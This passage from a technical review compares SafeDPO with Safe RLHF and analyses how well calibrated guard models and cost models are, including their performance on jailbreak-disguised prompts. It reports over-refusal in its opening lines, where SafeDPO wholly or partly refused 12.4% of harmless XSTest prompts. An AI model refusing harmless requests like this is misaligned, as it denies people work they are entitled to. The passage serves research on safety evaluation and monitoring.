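On XSTest, the benchmark for exaggerated caution, GPT-5.1 judged 100% of SafeDPO's responses to unsafe prompts harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. But SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint.

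A comparison with SafeDPO shows the averaging problem again. Under an earlier Safe RLHF cost model, the Safe RLHF policy had a lower average cost than SafeDPO (−11.8 against −7.7), but more of its responses scored above zero (8.75% against 4%). Kim and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of Safe RLHF disappeared under other judges. They attribute the advantage to overoptimization, because this cost model closely resembles the one used to train the policy.

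These results suggest that a developer can reach a high share of safe responses without a harm ranking, at least on prompts like those in this dataset. They are weaker evidence that the ranking adds nothing. The policy trained on harm comparisons with a margin was less safe than SafeDPO, but its training data also lacked helpfulness comparisons and kept the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Training on those pairs teaches the policy to prefer the milder unsafe answer, when giving neither may be better. A fairer test would add harm comparisons between safe responses to SafeDPO's training data and change nothing else.

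Most of the measures also count every unsafe response equally. A policy trained with SafeDPO learns nothing about severity from the pairs that the method discards, so its remaining failures could be worse than those of a policy trained on a harm ranking, even if they are equally rare. Having people grade the severity of the unsafe responses would show whether this happens.

SafeDPO produces a policy, not a cost model, so a developer who wants to filter responses or monitor a deployed model still needs a separate score. Kim and colleagues themselves used a cost model trained with both comparisons and labels to measure how safe their policies were.

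## How well calibrated safety classifiers are

A developer who blocks responses above a fixed risk, or limits the expected share of unsafe ones, needs probabilities that match observed frequencies. In theory, training on the classification loss alone produces such probabilities. Guard models, which developers run alongside a chatbot to classify users' prompts or the chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe, offer a way to check this. They typically learn from labels without a ranking loss, so if their probabilities are poorly calibrated, removing the ranking loss from a cost model won't guarantee good calibration.

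### Measuring the gap

To test calibration, researchers sort responses into groups, or bins, by the probability that the model gives them. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, as *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes it, with each bin weighted by its size:

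ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b and N is the total.

Take an invented cost model and 40 responses:

| Cost score | Stated chance of "unsafe" | Responses | Labelled unsafe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 90% | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| −0.85 | 30% | 10 | 1 | 20 |
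| −2.20 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The bins are equally large, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 20 points.

Many studies use a version of ECE that groups responses by the model's confidence in its verdict and compares that confidence with the share of correct verdicts. A response with a 10% chance of being unsafe then counts as a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence. In the example, 17 of the 20 verdicts with 90% confidence are correct, as are 13 of the 20 with 70% confidence. Both gaps are 5 points, so the ECE is 5 instead of 20. The model is overconfident in its "unsafe" verdicts and underconfident in its "safe" ones, and the two errors largely cancel. A misplaced zero line produces this pattern, so the confidence version can miss most of the resulting miscalibration.

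ECE is also noisy. In a bin of ten responses, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence shows an average gap of about 10 points by chance. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate tends to be too high and depends on the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE without assumptions about the data. They propose a substitute that compares cases with neighbouring predictions.

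### Nine guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Each guard is a language model that answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The team took the raw scores of the two words and turned their difference into a probability with the logistic function. They used the confidence version of ECE with 15 bins:

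| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Average ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | not tested | 28.0% |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | not tested | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4% |
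| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |

Even the lowest average calibration errors exceed 10%, and a single guard's error can vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On 2,000 responses from the Safe RLHF data, half of them unsafe, errors ranged from 9.4% for MD-Judge to 30.9% for the defensive version of Aegis Guard. Some of this error may reflect disagreement about what counts as unsafe, since the guards and datasets follow different lists of harms, but it is a problem for developers who rely on the probabilities whatever its cause.

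Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. In their appendix, they classify six of the nine guards as overconfident, all except MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis Guard. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

The three versions of Llama Guard mostly err by labeling unsafe responses as safe. On one set of responses, the original Llama Guard missed 67.3% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the safe ones. On another set, however, Llama Guard 3 missed 3.7% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 35.3% of the safe ones.

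Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate because confidence can't exceed 100%. Llama Guard missed 49.8% of the prompts in a HarmBench dataset that contains only unsafe prompts, but its ECE there was 68.1%. If both figures are right, at least 18 points of that ECE come from bins where Llama Guard was underconfident.

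### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar responses

Calibration was worse on prompts that attackers had disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Liu and colleagues found calibration errors of 35% to 69% when safety classifiers classified these prompts and 12% to 31% when they classified the responses. They suggest that the disguise changes the prompt more than it changes the response.

WildGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% on the disguised prompts, although its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%. With an F1 that high, at most 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so more than half of the calibration error must come from bins where WildGuard was underconfident. This does no harm at a threshold of 50%, but a developer who blocked only prompts that WildGuard rated more than 90% likely to be unsafe could let through attacks it had classified correctly.

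Liu and colleagues then split the responses by the language model that had written them. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. They take such differences as evidence that guards are unreliable on unfamiliar styles of response. However, each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so chance contributes a good deal to the differences. MD-Judge's ECE was 12.9% on the full set but at least 14.4% in each of the ten groups. This can happen because small samples inflate ECE and because errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are pooled.

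Safe RLHF changes the policy that produces the responses, so a cost model's probabilities may be accurate at the start of a round but inaccurate by the end.

Another experiment found an effect similar to the per-prompt offsets of ranking models. The researchers replaced responses with a blank space, which can't be harmful, and asked the guards to judge it. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% chance of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. Training on labels had evidently not taught the guard to judge a response independently of how harmful the request was.

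### Correcting the probabilities after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T. Setting T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50% without changing the verdicts. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest classification loss on labelled examples held back from training.

Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Average error on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 3.3 points. Fitting T on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better, reducing the three Llama Guards' error on one set of prompts by 4 to 9 points, compared with less than 3 points for the temperature fitted on XSTest.

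They also tried two corrections that need no labels. Both shift the scores by a constant instead of rescaling them:

- Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and subtracts the resulting log-odds from every score. It lowered the average error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction moved every score 5.3 points towards "unsafe".
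- Batch calibration estimates the shift from the guard's average probabilities on the test data. It raised the average error on prompts for all six guards. Without labels, it can't tell a biased guard from a dataset that really does contain mostly unsafe prompts.

With fresh labels, a developer can fit both a slope a and an offset b:

chance of "unsafe" = σ(a · C + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. It never moves the zero line, and the 40 invented responses show how much that matters:

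| Cost score | Observed share unsafe | Original probability | After temperature scaling (T = 1.28) | After an offset of −1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 70% | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 70% | 66% | 38% |
| −0.85 | 10% | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| −2.20 | 0% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| **ECE for "unsafe"** | | 20 points | 20 points | 1 point |
| **ECE for confidence** | | 5 points | under 1 point | 1 point |

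The temperature in the table is the one that minimizes the loss, and the offset is the best one with the slope left at 1. Temperature scaling makes the confidence version of ECE look almost perfect, while the stated chances of "unsafe" are as wrong as before. The offset repairs them by moving the switch from safe to unsafe to a raw score of 1.35. (Forty responses are too few in practice, since the fitted offset would have a standard error of about 0.4, and a fair test would use other responses.)

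This recalibration leaves the order of all responses unchanged as long as the slope is positive. It can correct a misplaced zero line and scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, but not wrong rankings or offsets that differ between prompts. *V-ECE* cites a result showing that a model's calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce its expected loss. The remaining loss comes from the score's limited ability to separate the classes and from disagreement among raters.

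Like the training labels, the fresh labels have to reflect the mix of responses that the filter will score. Suppose a developer recalibrates on data that are half unsafe, then deploys the filter where one response in a hundred is unsafe. If safe and unsafe responses otherwise look the same as before, a response rated 95% likely to be unsafe is really only about 16% likely to be.

### Guard models in 2026

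More recent results are better. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter guard on safe and harmful labels for text and images. The guard, which outputs one probability without writing out any reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced this to 1.5%. This is good evidence that labels alone can produce a fairly well-calibrated score. However, the training data and the benchmark came from the same public release, so they may have resembled each other more than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The 1.5% would also be optimistic if the temperature was fitted on the test responses.

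The guard was well calibrated but not especially accurate, and 17.2% of its verdicts were wrong. Its calibration made its confidence scores useful for finding likely errors. When Na set aside the half of the cases with the lowest confidence scores, the error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%. A developer could send the low-confidence half to a person or a larger model.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text is given each label, "unsafe" and "safe", instead of predicting the label directly. Its score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. The logistic function converts this score into the probability that the text is unsafe, assuming both labels are equally common. This approach is meant to make the guard account for the whole text, whereas an ordinary classifier can react to a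 few alarming words.

On benchmarks not used in training, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional guard. The largest version of Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better, however, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% against 92.7%. A model can therefore be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking, even when neither has a ranking loss.

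### Accuracy at one threshold and recall at another

Na compared the new guard with one that reasons in writing before each verdict. The reasoning guard scored 99.8% of cases at or near 0 or 1. When the threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, its recall fell to about a tenth of its original level.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, had studied this effect in more detail. They trained Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses, with and without reasoning:

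| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall with 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall with 3% false alarms | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall with 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning improved accuracy by almost 4 points but cut recall at the strictest setting by two-thirds. On the Safe RLHF responses, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 1.9% with reasoning and 13.0% without it.

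The researchers traced the cause by measuring the classifier's probability after each word of its reasoning. In one example, the probability it gave that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Across false alarms, the average probability rose steadily as the reasoning went on. False alarms therefore scored as high as correctly flagged responses.

An invented case shows why accuracy can't reveal this. Two classifiers each judge 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses:

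| Classifier | Unsafe responses above 0.5 | Safe responses above 0.5 | Accuracy | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 10 | 87.5% | All exactly 0.99 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 80% | Spread out, with 40 unsafe and 1 safe above 0.9 |

Classifier A is more accurate than classifier B, but to reduce A's false alarms from ten to one, a developer has to raise the threshold past 0.99, where A catches no unsafe responses. B with a threshold of 0.9 catches 40 unsafe responses with one false alarm. Accuracy depends on how many responses fall on the correct side of a single threshold, while recall at a strict false-alarm rate depends on how the unsafe responses score relative to the highest-scoring safe ones. Rescaling A's scores with a slope and an offset can't help, because it can't separate tied scores.

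Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning recovers some of the recall lost with reasoning at a low false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, Qwen 32B, a general language model not trained for the task, had a recall of 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the averaged scores. Averaging also gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%.

A cost model's classification accuracy at a threshold of zero doesn't measure its performance at other thresholds. Safe RLHF's unified cost model is about 86% accurate at zero, but that doesn't show how many unsafe responses it would catch if a deployed filter could wrongly block only one safe response in a hundred.

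### The missing test of a combined-loss cost model

There appears to be no published reliability diagram or calibration error for the safety probabilities of a cost model trained with the combined loss. The closest tests assess reward models' predicted choices among responses to the same prompt, which don't depend on where zero lies on the score scale. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) includes a reliability diagram for a model trained on comparisons, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports calibration errors for reward models on RewardBench 2.

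Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones, so only 56% of the flagged responses were unsafe. If the model were calibrated, its average predicted probability for the flagged responses would also be 56%. Most of their scores would then be only slightly above zero, which is unlikely for a model with widely spread scores. The result indirectly suggests poor calibration, unless the unexplained conversion of the scores misplaced the cut-off. A misplaced cut-off could also explain why the model accepted only 94 of 1,000 responses in the earlier test.

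A classifier trained on the same data without a ranking loss correctly labelled 444 of the safe responses and 526 of the unsafe ones, so the two classes were clearly separable. These counts don't show whether changing the offset would have let the Safe RLHF model separate them too.

*SWE-RM* (2025) tests calibration directly by treating a reward model's score for a coding agent's work as the probability of success and comparing it with whether the work succeeded. To test a cost model the same way, a researcher would collect new responses from several policies, have several raters label each one, and convert the raw scores to probabilities with the logistic function. The researcher should then bin responses by their predicted probability of being unsafe, not by confidence in the verdict. With 2,000 responses in ten equal bins, the observed frequency in a bin would typically vary by up to 3.5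 percentage points by chance. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which tests estimates of whether a guard's verdict is correct, computes ECE within each of 13 datasets before averaging. Computing ECE within each policy before averaging would similarly keep opposite errors in different policies from cancelling.

The researcher would then fit a slope and an offset on half of the responses and measure the error again on the other half. The outcome would point to the cause:

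| Finding | Likely cause | Would recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted offset is far from 0 | The zero line is in the wrong place | Yes |
| The fitted slope is well below 1 | The scores are too extreme | Yes |
| Some prompts have scores that are too high and others too low | Offsets between prompts remain | No |
| Responses that win their harm comparisons score too high, and those that lose score too low | The ranking loss pushes scores away from the label log-odds | Not fully |

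The researcher would also need to train a matching model without the comparisons before attributing the last finding to the ranking loss. The CS-RLHF experiments lacked this control.
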